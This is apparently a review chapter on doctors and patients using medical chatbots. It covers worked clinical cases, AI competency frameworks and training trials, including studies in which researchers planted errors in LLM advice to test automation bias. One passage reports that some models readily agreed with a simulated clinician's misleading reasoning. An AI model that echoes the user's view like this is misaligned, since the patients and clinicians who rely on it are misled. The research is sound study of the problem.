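The patient's question to the chatbot is worth reading because a wrong answer often results from information the question left out. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. The LLMs in the study, which newer ones have since replaced, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the whole scenario. People who used the same LLMs named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and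 people who used other sources, such as an ordinary internet search, did better. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and 16 began with a message that left out important information. In only seven of those 16 did the person add more symptoms later.

Bean and colleagues describe two people who sent very similar messages about the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. An LLM told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Because a good question can still get a bad answer, the doctor has to read both the patient's messages and the chatbot's replies.

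The clinician asks what the patient is afraid of before she corrects anything, because the diagnosis on the screen may not be what worries him. She credits the accurate parts of the answer because he may already have confirmed some of them elsewhere, and if she dismisses all of it, he has reason to doubt her too. She should check the disputed point against an outside source, such as a guideline, a drug reference or the laboratory's own notes, instead of asking the chatbot again. If the disagreement is with hospital software that she has overruled, she also has to explain her own decision.

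### A case where the chatbot is wrong

Suppose a 41-year-old woman has blood tests because she is tired, and she gets the results on her phone before her doctor has seen them. Her level of thyroxine, the thyroid's main hormone, is high, and her level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, is low. She types both numbers into a chatbot, which replies that she has an overactive thyroid, probably from Graves' disease, and lists treatments that include radioactive iodine and surgery. She comes in asking for a referral to a surgeon.

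The doctor asks to see the conversation. The patient's question to the chatbot contains two numbers and the word "tired". When the doctor asks what worries her most, the patient says she fears for her eyes more than she fears surgery, because Graves' disease damaged her aunt's eyes. The doctor examines her and finds a steady pulse, no tremor and healthy eyes. When asked about supplements, the patient says she takes high-dose biotin for her hair. Biotin can interfere with some laboratories' thyroid tests and make a normal thyroid look overactive.

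> "The chatbot read those numbers correctly," the doctor says. "They usually do mean an overactive thyroid, and I can see why you thought of your aunt. But it had no information about the biotin, which can distort the results of some versions of this test. Let's see whether our lab uses one of them."

The laboratory's website confirms that it does. The doctor and patient agree that the patient will stop the biotin for a week and repeat the test, and that she will call sooner if her heart races or her eyes become sore. If the second result is still abnormal, the doctor will refer her. The doctor says she has good reason to doubt the chatbot's diagnosis but no proof that it is wrong. The second test comes back normal, but the patient's tiredness still needs an explanation. She now knows to include her supplements the next time she asks a chatbot about a result.

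### A case where the chatbot is right

Suppose a 74-year-old woman takes spironolactone for heart failure, and her doctor prescribes trimethoprim for a urine infection. That evening she asks a chatbot whether the two drugs are safe together. It warns that they can raise potassium to a dangerous level and advises her to call her doctor before the next dose. She rings in the morning and apologises for bothering anyone.

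The doctor has seen chatbots warn about dozens of harmless combinations, so her first thought is to reassure the patient, but she opens a drug reference while they are still on the phone. The chatbot is right, because both drugs reduce the amount of potassium the kidneys remove. Her prescribing software had also flagged the interaction, in a list of five alerts that she clicked through.

> "You were right to ring, and the chatbot's warning was correct," she says. "I should have caught that yesterday. Please don't take any more trimethoprim, and leave out today's spironolactone until I've seen a blood test. I'd like you to come in for the test this morning, and I'll prescribe a different antibiotic."

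Most of the seven steps are unnecessary in this case because the chatbot had missed nothing important. The doctor still checks the point, admits the error and changes the plan. The doctor also records what happened, since other patients may be taking the same pair of drugs.

The clinician might worry that the patient will now believe everything the chatbot tells her. A chatbot has most of what it needs to answer a question about two named drugs, and anyone can check the answer in a reference. But the right explanation for a puzzling blood result may depend on a fact the patient doesn't know to mention. The clinician can tell her that it's reasonable to keep using the chatbot to spot interactions, as long as she calls before stopping a heart medicine.

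### The chatbot as a third party

One view is that the chatbot has become a third party in the doctor–patient relationship. Xu told Columbia DBMI that AI could be "a bridge into the doctor–patient relationship rather than a competing authority". He would like patients to bring what they noticed, what they learned, what is still uncertain and what they want to ask, rather than a conclusion.

A chatbot is in some ways like a relative who comes to the appointment. A sensible doctor does not ignore a daughter who has been reading about her father's illness, because she will talk to him again after the appointment. The patient may also go back to the chatbot, so the doctor can write down the facts that changed the doctor's own conclusion for him to include in his next question.

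But a relative knows the patient, has to live with the outcome and holds an opinion that the doctor can question. A chatbot's answer depends on who is typing and how. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, some models readily agreed with a simulated clinician. The study did not test patients, but a patient who types that his doctor brushed him off may get agreement just as easily. A doctor who treats the chatbot as a rival with settled views overestimates its consistency and risks turning the appointment into a contest over who knows more facts, which she may lose. Medical Economics (2026) quotes a comment that clinicians gain credibility by showing they are "not just an interpreter of data". In the thyroid case, the doctor examined the patient and asked about her aunt and about supplements.

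### Do chatbots erode trust in doctors?

Some evidence supports the fear that patients will trust a chatbot over their doctor. In the Talker Research survey, about 60% of Americans who used AI for health said they would be willing to trust a chatbot's advice even if it contradicted their doctor's. But this was a commercial survey about a hypothetical conflict. In the self-diagnosis study described in the previous section, patients who faced a real conflict rarely sided with the AI.

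Polls disagree about how much users trust chatbots. KFF found that 69% of people who used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount for health information, while Gallup found that only 33% of recent users trusted it. Gallup let people choose a neutral answer, and a third of them did, which may explain much of the gap.

Yesil (2026) claims the opposite in *Patients using AI trust their doctors more*. The article summarises a study in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, for which researchers interviewed 48 adults and surveyed 546 people in China who had used generative AI for health advice. Those who rated the AI's quality more highly were more likely to say it had helped them confirm and understand their doctor's diagnosis. People who said this also tended to trust their doctors more.

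The headline goes well beyond those results. Everyone in the survey used AI, so it cannot show whether users trust doctors more than non-users do. The survey also relied on self-reports from a non-random sample. A cheerful person might rate the chatbot, the diagnosis and the doctor highly, which would produce the same pattern even if none of the three ratings affected the others.

The study may still have identified how chatbots can help. If a patient trusts his doctor more because a chatbot confirmed her diagnosis, he might well trust her less when it contradicts her, which would fit the Dr. Alex experiment in the previous section. She might keep his trust by explaining the difference. Nobody seems to have tested these effects over a series of real appointments. Encouragingly, 46% of Americans who had used AI for health information told Gallup that it made them more confident when talking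 to a provider.

### When the real problem is access to care

All this advice assumes that the patient has a doctor to talk to. Some people ask a chatbot because they do not, and correcting their beliefs about AI will not give them one. In the Gallup survey, 16% of recent users had turned to AI because they could not get to a provider and 14% because they could not pay for a visit. Among those with household incomes below $24,000, 32% had turned to AI because they could not pay, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more. KFF found that 38% of users under 30 said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

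Such a patient cannot follow a doctor's advice to "always check with me first." The patient may know that the chatbot is unreliable. Raynes and Maese found that only 4% of recent users strongly trusted its accuracy, yet some people had skipped a visit because of it. However, NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. They may be making the best of what they have, or they may have had fewer chances to hear a doctor correct AI's answers.

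In the KFF poll, 65% of users said that wanting quick information was a major reason for going to a chatbot, while 19% named cost and 18% named the lack of a provider or appointment. Access to care is therefore not the main reason for most users, and a good conversation with a clinician can still help them a lot. But a clinician cannot tell whether access was a patient's reason without asking why he went to the chatbot.

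If the answer is money or waiting times, the plan should include a way to reach someone, such as a nurse's phone line, a portal message, a low-cost clinic or a free follow-up call. She can also tell him which symptoms need emergency care whatever a chatbot advises. This is the help he is least likely to get from the chatbot, since people in the study by Bean and colleagues were no better at choosing the right level of care with an LLM than without one. Newer models may do better. Patients who cannot get an appointment will not hear this from her, so reaching them depends on the health system and the companies that build the chatbots.

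## What competency frameworks ask of clinicians

Clinicians are unlikely to pick up all these skills by chance, so educators and professional bodies have begun writing competency frameworks, which list the skills they expect clinicians to have.

### Why "understands AI" is not a competency

A competency is an ability that a teacher can teach and an examiner can observe. "Understands AI" is too vague to qualify, because two examiners could watch the same doctor and disagree about whether she does. A more specific requirement can be easy to observe and still test the wrong skill. *AI Competency* (Tsuei, 2026), an editorial for medical educators, gives "explain how deep learning works" as an example of a foundational competency, but a resident could explain this well and still accept an AI's false mark on a mammogram.

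Other requirements are almost impossible to fail. One objective in *What and when*, a study that used expert consensus to choose AI learning objectives for medical students, is to "undertake continuous learning to remain updated on emerging AI technologies". This is good advice, but it is too general for an examiner to assess.

Educators usually develop a competency in four steps: they list what people should be able to do, design training to fit, choose an assessment and set a pass level. Tsuei observes that most discussion of AI is still about the first step, and the lists are already long. The review *What the AI era doctor should know* (2026) gathered 564 statements from 54 publications and condensed them into 37 competencies and 170 learning objectives for medical students.

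*What the AI era doctor should know* lists 170 objectives. The largest group, with 49, covers theory and foundations. Another 33 cover critical appraisal of AI output, the skill closest to overriding it. These appraisal objectives matter most at the bedside, but they depend more heavily on opinion. Nine of the 33 lost their support when the reviewers excluded editorials and opinion pieces, compared with five of the 49 on theory.

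### Three abilities compared

In *From Agents to Governance*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose three tiers of skills for clinicians who work with LLMs. Tier 1 is for all clinical staff and covers writing prompts, supervising AI agents (systems that carry out several steps by themselves), checking outputs, protecting privacy and talking to patients. Tier 2 is for "superusers" who evaluate tools, and tier 3 is for leaders who govern them. Each skill comes with a sample behavior an examiner could observe.

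*AI-Mediated Relational Competence in Medical Education* (McGrath, 2026) focuses on the clinician's relationship with the patient. *How should we train clinicians for artificial intelligence in healthcare?* (Misra, Keane and Hogg, 2024) sets out what different groups of UK clinicians need to learn.

The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) has developed national AI competencies for students, trainees and practising physicians. Its project page, *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, scheduled the final report for fall 2026, and by late October the AAMC listed *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* among its publications. In August, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published five responsibilities for physicians, summarised in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

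The table compares what these five require. The AAMC row covers the project's stated aims, which are broader than individual competencies.

| Framework | Overriding an output | Explaining AI to patients | Correcting misperceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Correct an invented reference or dose after checking the record and guidelines; block an AI agent's inappropriate request | Tell patients when AI is used, explain its output and limits, and record consent or refusal where needed | No behavior listed |
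| McGrath | Check the output against clinical findings and give a reason that does not depend on the tool | Explain when and how AI informed care, and separate its input from the clinician's judgement | Avoid overstating AI's authority; take worries about bias seriously |
| Misra and colleagues | Know which patients a tool is unsuitable for and how its errors may appear | Answer basic questions and explain broadly why AI is used | Know that current clinical AI does not continually learn from patient data |
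| AAMC's stated aims | Use and evaluate AI effectively | Not mentioned separately | Not mentioned |
| AMA and Digital Medicine Society | Apply clinical judgement when weighing evidence and risks | Maintain trust and help patients understand their care | Not mentioned separately |

Almost all the requirements on overriding are about catching the AI's mistakes. None requires a clinician to recognise when the AI is right and she is wrong, so a doctor who rejected every output could meet most of them. This omission is serious because physicians in the CORA study often rejected good advice.

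The five frameworks give the least attention to correcting patients' misperceptions. McGrath covers patients who distrust the clinic's AI, but none of the frameworks lists what a clinician should do when a patient arrives with a chatbot's answer.

Misra and colleagues name one misconception, that current products keep learning from patient data, but it is hard to write a correction that will stay true. Tsuei, by contrast, wants trainees to know that AI models can keep changing with live data, because their performance may drift. A tool can also get worse without learning anything. In a hypothetical example from Cao and colleagues, a hospital changes its note template and the accuracy of its discharge-summary tool drops below the required 95%. It would be safer to teach clinicians to ask whether a tool has changed and when it was last tested.

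Other professional bodies are still working on their requirements. In November, the American Academy of Nursing (2026) and the Council of Medical Specialty Societies launched a three-year programme that should produce a national framework for interprofessional teams. Their reviews of medicine and nursing both concluded that being ready for AI means more than knowing how to operate a tool. Google, whose philanthropic arm is supporting the $10 million programme, has a commercial interest in clinicians adopting AI.

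### The NHS, DECODE and the white paper

In England, Health Education England and the NHS AI Lab grouped the workforce by people's roles in relation to AI instead of by profession. Misra and colleagues report that this work defined five groups, called archetypes, and three tiers of learning needs. One archetype, "drivers", sets the direction for AI and brings together the expertise to introduce it safely. The NHS work deliberately left educators to decide what each profession should learn. Misra and colleagues understand why, but worry that nobody will take responsibility if it is unclear who has to learn what.

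The competency frameworks suggest that all clinicians need a few hours of training on the basics of AI. Most also need training on the products they use. Vendors should provide this with help from the hospital, since a vendor may not know the local risks. Some clinicians need to become clinical champions, whose work typically starts at least two years before a tool goes live.

Health Education England also has an AI and Digital Healthcare Technologies Capability Framework. A recent white paper, which Patient Safety Learning summarises in *Clinical competency in the age of AI*, examined 23 frameworks, including this one and DECODE, an international consensus framework. The white paper also brought together 445 studies in a systematic narrative synthesis, which combines findings in prose instead of pooling them statistically.

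According to the summary, the frameworks barely cover the abilities most critical to patient safety: appraising AI recommendations, detecting biased outputs, escalating concerns and protecting clinicians' professional and moral accountability. For frontline staff, the frameworks mostly reduce these abilities to awareness statements. For example, a nurse might have to know that AI can be biased, but not have to spot a biased output. The white paper proposes assessable abilities in five domains for three career stages.

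The table above partly supports this finding. Cao and colleagues give every clinician specific checks to perform but reserve bias detection for superusers.

The summary names no author, so readers cannot judge the expertise or interests behind the white paper. It also cites alert override rates of 90–96% to support the claim that overload leads clinicians to accept AI uncritically, but these rates mean that clinicians reject most alerts. They may be rejecting them uncritically, which needs different training.

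The summary also overstates a colonoscopy study by treating it as proof that AI erodes skill. Endoscopists' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28% to 22% after three months of AI assistance. The drop is worrying, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. These problems do not undermine the comparison of the 23 frameworks, which is the white paper's most useful contribution.

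### AI-mediated relational competence

McGrath argues that AI competency frameworks focus on what clinicians know about a tool and neglect how they treat the patient while using it. As a remedy, McGrath proposes AI-mediated relational competence, which has six parts, and gives examples of good and worrying behavior for each. The table paraphrases some of these examples.

| Part | Competent | Concerning |
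|---|---|---|
| Empathic presence | Responds to the patient's emotions while using the tool | Stares at the screen and misses them |
| Trustworthiness | Admits uncertainty and respects the patient's choices | Presents the AI output as beyond question |
| Transparency in AI use | Explains AI's part in plain language | Hides it or retreats into jargon |
| Relational judgement | Pauses the tool when it makes the patient uneasy | Carries on despite visible discomfort |
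| Accountable human decision-making | Checks the output and records the reasoning | Attributes the decision to the system |
| Equity-aware trust-building | Takes worries about bias seriously and explains known limits | Dismisses mistrust as irrational |

McGrath separates trustworthiness from empathy because a clinician can have one without the other. A kind, attentive doctor may still tell a frightened patient that the software is never wrong. Clinicians also need more than empathy to answer some of patients' questions, such as whether a recommendation came from the doctor or the AI. If examiners gave a single mark for communication, they could overlook the false claim because of the doctor's warmth, just as the patient might.

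Trustworthiness also differs from transparency. A doctor who tells a patient that AI scored his risk, but does it so brusquely that he is afraid to ask anything, has been transparent without giving him a good reason to trust her.

McGrath's proposal mainly adds a set of behaviors that an examiner can look for. An earlier framework, reported in HealthITAnalytics' *Researchers Outline AI-Related Clinical Competencies for Health Professionals*, already had "AI-enhanced clinical encounters" as one of its six domains. McGrath concedes that the proposal's six parts overlap with existing teaching on empathy, ethics and professionalism.

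It also provides five levels for judging how seriously a medical school teaches them:

1. Implicit or absent: the school assumes that students will pick the skills up.
2. Introduced: they appear in isolated sessions.
3. Integrated: several courses or placements reinforce them.
4. Assessed: examiners test students on them.
5. Competency-based: the results affect feedback, extra training or progression.

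These levels help explain two statistics that seem to conflict. The AAMC reports that 77% of US and Canadian medical schools included AI in their curricula in 2024, up from 53% a year earlier. Patient Safety Learning reports that more than 75% of medical students receive no formal AI education. The figures may cover different countries and years, but a school could also count towards the 77% by offering a single lecture, which would put it at level 2.

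A high level would not guarantee good practice either. McGrath warns that students who are taught to tell patients about AI will discount that lesson if their supervisors never do it.

McGrath's article is a viewpoint, and nobody has validated the six parts or the five levels. Researchers would still have to show that independent assessors give the same school the same level, and that students at higher-level schools perform better. Until then, McGrath recommends that schools use the levels to plan their own teaching and not to compare themselves with other schools.

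### Choosing a tool or writing a better prompt

Cao and colleagues put prompt engineering, the skill of writing precise instructions for an LLM, first in tier 1. Tsuei argues in an editorial that choosing the right LLM may become more important. The editorial builds on an article by Hsieh and colleagues, who found that better instructions improved LLMs' performance but made less difference to more advanced models. Tsuei therefore ranks AI skills in three levels, from understanding LLMs, to using them well, to choosing the one that suits the clinical problem.

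The study by Lopez and colleagues supports this argument, since misleading reasoning from a clinician badly affected some models and hardly affected others. But it also supports continuing to teach people what to type, because a doctor whose hospital provides only an easily swayed model can leave her own diagnosis out of the prompt.

To choose a tool well, clinicians need figures on how each one performs with similar patients, and they often cannot get them. Tsuei notes that the FDA's database sometimes lacks entire columns, and suggests that clinicians elsewhere could use data that developers disclose under the EU AI Act. Those disclosures will not help much until the Act's delayed duties for medical devices take effect. Tsuei also hopes that companies will publish better figures if a generation of doctors learns to ask for them.

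The AMA's October 2026 framework for AI agents gives clinicians questions to ask on four topics, which Kallur lists in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*: what the AI does, what evidence shows that it can do this, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. The framework is not binding, and much of it is addressed to organisations.

Most clinicians do not buy their hospital's software, so for them choosing a tool usually means deciding whether an approved one suits the task. A radiologist who relies more on qXR's marks for fluid than on its marks for the hilum is using this skill.

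### From a vague requirement to a testable one

"Critically appraises AI recommendations" is a typical vague requirement. To make it testable, an educator has to state the behavior, the conditions and the pass standard. The testable version below is an invented example for a radiology resident.

> The resident receives 20 chest CT scans and any earlier scans of the same patients. She reads each scan and records her view, then sees a nodule detector's output and follows or overrides it. The output is wrong on eight scans, but she does not know how many are wrong. She has 90 minutes and may consult guidelines but not colleagues. She passes if she follows at least 10 of the 12 correct outputs, overrides at least six of the eight wrong ones, and supports every override with a finding that another radiologist can check.

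Residents need separate marks for overriding the detector's wrong outputs and for following its right ones. A resident who copied the detector would be right on 12 of the 20 scans, enough to pass if the only standard were 60% overall. She fails here because she overrides none of the wrong outputs. A resident who distrusts all AI also fails, because she follows none of the right ones.

The pass marks are only illustrations, and a 20-scan test is a rough measure. Suppose each scan tests the resident's judgement independently. If she usually judges 90% of both right and wrong outputs correctly, she has about an 86% chance of meeting both marks. If she usually judges 80% correctly, her chance falls to about 44%. A department using the result to decide whether someone could work unsupervised would need more scans or a second attempt.

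The detector is also wrong far more often than a useful hospital tool should be. The test therefore cannot show whether the resident will still look for errors after a month in which the tool makes none, and vignette studies have the same limitation.

An educator could test the neglected third ability in a similar way. In each case, an actor would play a patient who brings a printed chatbot conversation. The clinician would have to read what the patient typed, identify any important fact the chatbot lacked, check the disputed point in a reliable source and agree on a safe plan. The chatbot would be right in half of the cases, so a clinician who always sided against it would fail those.

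### Do new lists overload the curriculum?

Trainees already struggle to fit in everything they have to learn. At one hour each, the 170 objectives in the review would take a student more than four 40-hour weeks. Misra and colleagues also point out that clinical AI has no unique characteristics. Doctors have always dealt with illegible notes, unreliable computers and mistakes in their own reasoning. They argue that much of what clinicians need to answer patients' questions about AI comes from existing skills in communication and clinical reasoning.

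The proposals are less demanding than the full list. Cao and colleagues want the general workforce to learn only tier 1, within existing courses on subjects such as evidence-based medicine and patient safety. They also say hospitals should give staff protected time for the advanced tiers. But Misra and colleagues' "few hours" for all clinicians is an estimate, and they do not report testing whether it is enough.

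Existing skills matter, but they do not automatically transfer to working with AI. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, and general AI-literacy training did not fully protect physicians either. Clinicians probably need to practise familiar skills on cases that include AI outputs.

A few skills are new, such as checking which records a tool could read, or noticing that an LLM has merely repeated the doctor's diagnosis. Teachers could fit most of the others into existing exercises. A class that interprets chest X-rays could include some that software has marked, with a few of the marks wrong. Students who practise breaking bad news could do so with an actor playing a patient who has already asked a chatbot.

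Tsuei raises a different worry about competency-based teaching in general. Examiners may test what is easy to measure, and learners may then neglect the deeper understanding they need in unfamiliar situations. The resident in the worked example could learn to expect about eight wrong outputs and override until she reached that number. Examiners could make this harder by varying the number of errors between sittings.

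AI tools also change faster than most of medicine, so educators need to decide when to revise a competency. A fixed review every few years might miss a major change in how clinicians use AI. Requirements that describe a clinical behavior, such as checking a dose against the patient's kidney function, should last longer than instructions for prompting a particular model. A school short of time could cut some of the theory first.

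## Training programmes and what the trials show

Hospitals and universities run programmes of ten minutes to a year that are meant to build these skills. Several trials have measured how trained clinicians perform with AI, but they provide very little evidence of how much the training contributed to that performance.

### Kinds of programme

Short AI-literacy courses are the easiest to run. In *Empowering nursing students during AI era*, 1,000 nursing students at Sohag University in Egypt took a ten-session course that mixed classroom and online teaching. A month after it ended, their average scores had risen from 15 to 30 out of 32 for knowledge and from 67 to 122 out of 136 for acceptance of AI. But nurses who accept AI more readily may also accept more of its mistakes, which neither score measures.

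Trainees may not need much help with the basics. Syeda, Alriyami and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing tomorrow’s physicians for AI-driven healthcare*, surveyed 154 medical and dental trainees in the United Arab Emirates. They had little formal AI training, yet 87% chose the correct definition of AI. (Only 7% of the trainees invited took part, so the keen ones are probably over-represented.)

Case exercises give people practice at judging AI advice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes one for second-year medical students, which consists of a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and one diagnostic case. Students rank the possible diagnoses, consult a chatbot and rank them again. Teachers can plant errors in the AI's advice to make sure that students encounter some. Researchers in Lahore did this in a test that gave physicians 75 minutes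 to work through six written cases, three of which came with flawed AI advice. The format would also work as a lesson, with the teacher revealing the errors afterwards and asking what could have exposed them.

In *Generative AI–Assisted Simulation Training Is Associated with Higher Post-Intervention Diagnostic Communication Scores*, medical students practised telling patients played by AI that they had type 2 diabetes, obesity or breast cancer. They held ten conversations for each diagnosis and received automated feedback. Two physicians scored the students' conversations with human actors before and after the programme, and the scores rose. The study had no control group, and the students did not practise discussing AI. A teacher could adapt the format by having the simulated patient arrive with a chatbot's answer.

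Fellowships train the few clinicians who will introduce and oversee AI tools. The NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI, for example, lasts a year and runs alongside the fellow's clinical job. Fellows attend teaching and join a project to bring an AI tool into a hospital. A fellowship suits the clinical champions described in the previous section but is far more training than most staff need.

### Supervised use on the ward

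Trainees also use AI when caring for real patients, often before anyone has taught them how. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) proposes a method for supervisors called DEFT-AI. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about AI use.

Suppose a resident is treating a confused woman of 80, and a chatbot has suggested a urinary infection. The conversation with her supervisor might go like this:

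1. **Diagnosis.** The supervisor asks what the resident thinks is wrong and how she used the AI. She shows him her prompt, which mentions the confusion and a positive urine test.
2. **Evidence.** He asks what supports the diagnosis, what counts against it and how she checked the chatbot's answer. She realises that the woman has no fever or urinary symptoms.
3. **Feedback.** He asks her to assess her own reasoning before he comments on it. She notices that her prompt left out an opioid painkiller the woman started two days ago.
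4. **Teaching.** He explains that many older women have bacteria in their urine without being ill, so a positive test can mislead a doctor as easily as a chatbot.
5. **AI recommendation.** He suggests that next time she write down her own diagnoses first, include the full drug list in the prompt, and then ask what she has missed.

A supervisor who heard only "urinary infection" could not tell whether the resident had reasoned her way to it or copied it. But the method requires a supervisor who has time and can judge the AI's answer, and some supervisors will know less about chatbots than their residents. The article proposes DEFT-AI but does not test it.

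Clinicians also need to check what AI writes. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot in which AI drafted summaries of 100 hospital stays. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of the physicians', but senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI's.

### Three trials in Lahore

A team led from the Lahore University of Management Sciences has run three randomised trials with physicians in Pakistan who had trained in using LLMs. In each trial, the physicians had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. Reviewers, who did not know which group each physician was in, scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the suggested next steps.

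*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the first trial. Half the physicians could use GPT-4o as well as their usual resources, and the other half had only the usual ones. According to LUMS, all 58 who finished had taken 20 hours of training, which included how to recognise the AI's mistakes. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it. Both groups took about the same time per case.

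GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it. But LUMS reports that physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases. Lead researcher Ihsan Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seems to have missed. Some of those results may be due to chance, because scores on single cases vary a lot.

The second trial tested what happens when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on LLMs' capabilities, prompt writing and critical evaluation of their output. All could then consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of those cases. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), called for subtle errors that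 a trained doctor could still identify.

Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses also scored lower, at 76.1% against 90.5%. Viewing the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group chose to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

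The third trial tested whether changing what physicians saw on the screen could protect them from wrong advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw two warnings. One showed how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, and the other was a traffic-light signal for each case.

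According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three LLMs from different companies set the traffic light by rating their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

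| Trial | Physicians | Groups compared | Adjusted difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | 58 | GPT-4o and usual resources, or usual resources only | 27.5 points higher with GPT-4o |
| Planted errors | 44 | Advice with errors planted in three of six cases, or in none | 14.0 points lower with planted errors |
| Warnings | 72 | Flawed advice with warnings, or without them | 7.6 points higher with warnings |

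The third result is promising but hard to interpret. Physicians saw both warnings together, so either one could have produced the gain. The score also combines the sound and the flawed cases, so it is unclear whether physicians rejected more bad advice or accepted more good advice. The researchers also planted the errors themselves. Other LLMs may catch a planted error more easily than one ChatGPT makes on its own, because models can be prone to the same errors.

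None of the three trials measures the effect of training, because every participant in every group had already been trained. The first shows how access to GPT-4o affects trained physicians, the second how planted errors affect them, and the third how warnings affect them.

Comparing the first result with the earlier GPT-4 trial that Sánchez reviews doesn't show that the training helped. The LLM barely helped physicians in the earlier trial, and poor prompting was one suggested explanation. But physicians without AI scored 74% in that trial and only 43% in Lahore, so AI had much more room to help in Lahore. The trials also used different versions of the model. To find out what the training added, researchers would have to compare trained and untrained physicians using GPT-4o on the same cases.

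Clinicians' gains on written cases may not improve patients' outcomes either. In the Kenyan trial mentioned earlier, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had an LLM's help and 2.0% of the others. The difference was not significant after adjustment.

### Do the planted errors show automation bias?

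The Lahore team attributes the result of the second trial to automation bias. Zwaan and colleagues object that wrong information from any source lowers scores. The physicians might have done just as badly if a respected colleague or an outdated textbook had given them the same wrong advice. The trial compared good AI advice with bad AI advice, so it cannot show whether physicians defer to AI in particular.

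The experiments by Vinas and colleagues support this objection, because internet users were misled in the same way by wrong labels that nobody had presented as coming from AI. Researchers could settle the question by giving physicians identical wrong advice and attributing it at random to an AI, a colleague or a reference book.

Another problem with the comparison is that physicians in the planted-error group, who received bad advice on three cases, also missed the good advice that the other group received on those cases. Even a physician who spotted and ignored every planted error would have had less help than one in the other group.

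In the first trial, access to GPT-4o raised scores by 27.5 points, so losing its help on half the cases might lower them by about 13.8 points. The planted errors lowered scores by 14.0 points, so the whole drop could come from missing good advice, with no extra harm from the bad advice. This estimate is rough because the two trials involved different physicians and presented the AI's advice differently. But the trial with planted errors had no group without AI, so it cannot rule out this explanation.

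*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem. Each physician decided how to treat four to six patients and received AI advice on all but one, whom the researchers chose at random. Physicians chose the best treatment in 106 of the 225 cases without advice (47%), which measures how well they did alone.

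The second trial is still worrying, whatever the cause. The physicians had just spent 20 hours learning about LLMs, including how to evaluate their output, yet they did much worse when some of the advice was wrong. The cause matters for course design. If physicians defer to AI in particular, they need to learn how it fails, but if they accept any plausible advice, they would gain more from practice at testing a diagnosis, whoever suggested it.

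### Tests of the training itself

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to training in working with AI or to no training, and then measured how they handled correct and incorrect AI advice. Randomised trials of teaching *with* AI are easier to find, and *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* pools many of them. However, practising history-taking with an AI patient does not necessarily teach a student when to override an AI.

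The closest test of training is a small study, Kim, Schramm and colleagues' *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis* (2025), in which nine radiology residents in Munich worked through three sets of ten difficult brain scans. They used ordinary internet searches for the first set and an LLM-based search engine for the second. Before the third, they had a tutorial of up to ten minutes on using the LLM. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 32.2% of cases with ordinary searches, 44.8% with the LLM and 62.5% after the tutorial.

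The tutorial taught residents to describe the abnormality in detail, especially its location, and to include only the relevant medical history. It also warned them about loaded terms such as "juxtacortical", which doctors associate so strongly with multiple sclerosis that it can push an LLM towards that diagnosis. After the tutorial, the share of queries written as full instructions rose from 35% to 95%.

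However, the tutorial always came last, so the residents may have improved partly because they had already spent a session with the LLM. Easier scans can't explain the improvement, because different residents used each method on each set of scans. The statistical tests also treated the answers as independent, although each resident contributed as many as 30.

The tutorial taught residents how to get better answers from the LLM, not how to catch wrong ones. Residents felt confident or very confident in 54% of cases, up from 31%, while the LLM hallucinated about as often as before. Nobody reported whether residents also became more confident in the cases they got wrong. Some still struggled to describe the scans because they did not know enough anatomy, which prompting advice could not fix.

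The student exercise described by Hayden and colleagues had more participants but no comparison group. Of 185 students, 65 ranked the diagnoses more accurately after using the chatbot, 26 ranked them less accurately and 94 did not change. The students who did worst at first improved the most. They may have needed the most help, but people who score very badly on one attempt also tend to do better on the next by chance.

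Students whose accuracy rose or fell reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for that, because a student can know that the chatbot changed her mind without knowing whether the chatbot was right. The exercise also cannot show whether the lecture helped, since every student attended it.

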